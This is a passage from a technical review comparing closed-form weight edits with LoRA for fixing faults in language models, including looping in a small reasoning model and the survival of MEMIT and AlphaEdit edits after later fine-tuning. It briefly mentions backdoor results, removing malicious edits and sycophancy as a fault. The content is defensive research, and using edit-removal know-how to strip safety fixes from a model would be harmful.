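The test strongly favoured the formula because the damage had the simple shape that the formula is designed to remove. Even so, the formula doesn't restore the original weights exactly. If an original column is (1, 2) and the damage adds (3, 0), removing the whole horizontal component leaves (0, 2) instead of (1, 2). The same family of formulas did little good on three undamaged models. In nine trials, it lowered the number of correct answers in five, raised it in three and left the model unchanged in one. Sycophancy that emerged from ordinary training is unlikely to be confined to one direction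 in 64 columns.

### A closed-form edit against LoRA

*Writing Weights or Training Them?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a formula-based weight edit with LoRA as ways to correct a naturally occurring fault. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reasons in text before it answers, often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. The edit, a published patch, removes a direction associated with this looping from one MLP matrix in each of two layers. The LoRA adapters cover all 24 layers and were trained on worked solutions to two kinds of spatial puzzle. The rank-1 and main rank-16 adapters started from the patched model.

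In one puzzle, the model has to say whether a landmark is ahead, behind, left or right of an observer. In the other, StepGame, it has to give the position of one character relative to another. Two further tasks, which were not in the training data, test for side effects. In these, the model has to say which of two points is closer to a third, on a map in the first task and in terms of product prices and weights in the second. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

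| Change | Landmark (of 128) | StepGame (of 200) | Map distance (of 128) | Product distance (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 13 | 17 |
| Patch | 28.3 | 67.3 | 120.3 | 118.0 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 128.0 | 197.7 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 127.7 | 189.0 | 0 | 0 |

To control for size, the study randomly rearranged the patch's entries within each matrix. This kept the Frobenius norm and the largest single change the same but removed the gain completely, with 1 and 3 landmark questions right in two trials. The patch therefore works because of its direction. The control doesn't match the patch in every norm, because scattering the entries of a change that removes one direction should lower its spectral norm. The study also has no control that matches LoRA to the patch in size, so the difference between them may partly reflect how far each moved the weights.

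LoRA's side effects look like a small version of emergent misalignment. The adapters treated the distance questions as StepGame puzzles, answering "upper-right" when asked to choose between B and C. Rank made little difference, since the rank-1 adapter failed almost as completely as the rank-16 one. The training data mattered more. An adapter trained on landmarks alone got only 12 StepGame questions right because it used the landmark method for those too, and training on both puzzles solved that problem. Adding some distance questions to the training data might well have prevented the failures on them in the same way, and Yang, Huang and colleagues suggest this as the next experiment.

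The patch and the adapters also did different jobs. The unpatched model got 123 of the map questions right when its separate reasoning mode was switched off and it was told to reason in its answer. It could already compare distances and only needed to stop looping. On the landmark puzzle, where the model lacked the skill, patching it did no better than always giving the same answer. Five attempts to add the missing skills with further formula-based edits all failed. One could expect such edits to work well when a single removable obstacle causes a behaviour fault, and badly when the model has to learn a new way of responding.

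### Whether a fix survives later training

Developers often fine-tune a corrected model again for another purpose. The backdoor results suggest that LoRA would preserve an earlier fix better than full fine-tuning. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested this on factual edits in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* They edited models with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, fine-tuned them on 170,000 common-sense questions, and measured how many edits still worked. The table shows the results for 100 zsRE edits, with no distance limit on the later training.

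| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

Averaged over all the settings on this dataset, edits lost 38% of their success after full fine-tuning and just under 30% after LoRA, but which method did more harm depended on the model. Full fine-tuning destroyed most edits in Llama-2 but had little effect on them in GPT-J, where LoRA did more harm. Differences in how far each run moved the weights, or in the learning rates, could explain this. These results show that LoRA doesn't reliably preserve earlier edits.

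AlphaEdit's edits generally faded more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit writes into directions that the model's stored knowledge doesn't use, where later training can easily shrink or rotate the change. But they also argue that fine-tuning concentrates on other directions, which should leave such edits intact. The edits may instead fade because fine-tuning changes the keys. An AlphaEdit edit responds only to the part of a key that lies in the unused directions, and if that part is small, a slight shift in the earlier layers could be enough to remove it.

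Training only the edited layers removed edits effectively but slightly reduced performance on the new task. This is useful to someone who suspects a malicious edit and knows which layers it would be in. The paper is less clear about whether developers can preserve a fix by training only the other layers. Its introduction recommends this, but its abstract reports that it damaged more edits than full fine-tuning did. Until this is resolved, it is safer to retest the fix after any later training and reapply it if necessary.
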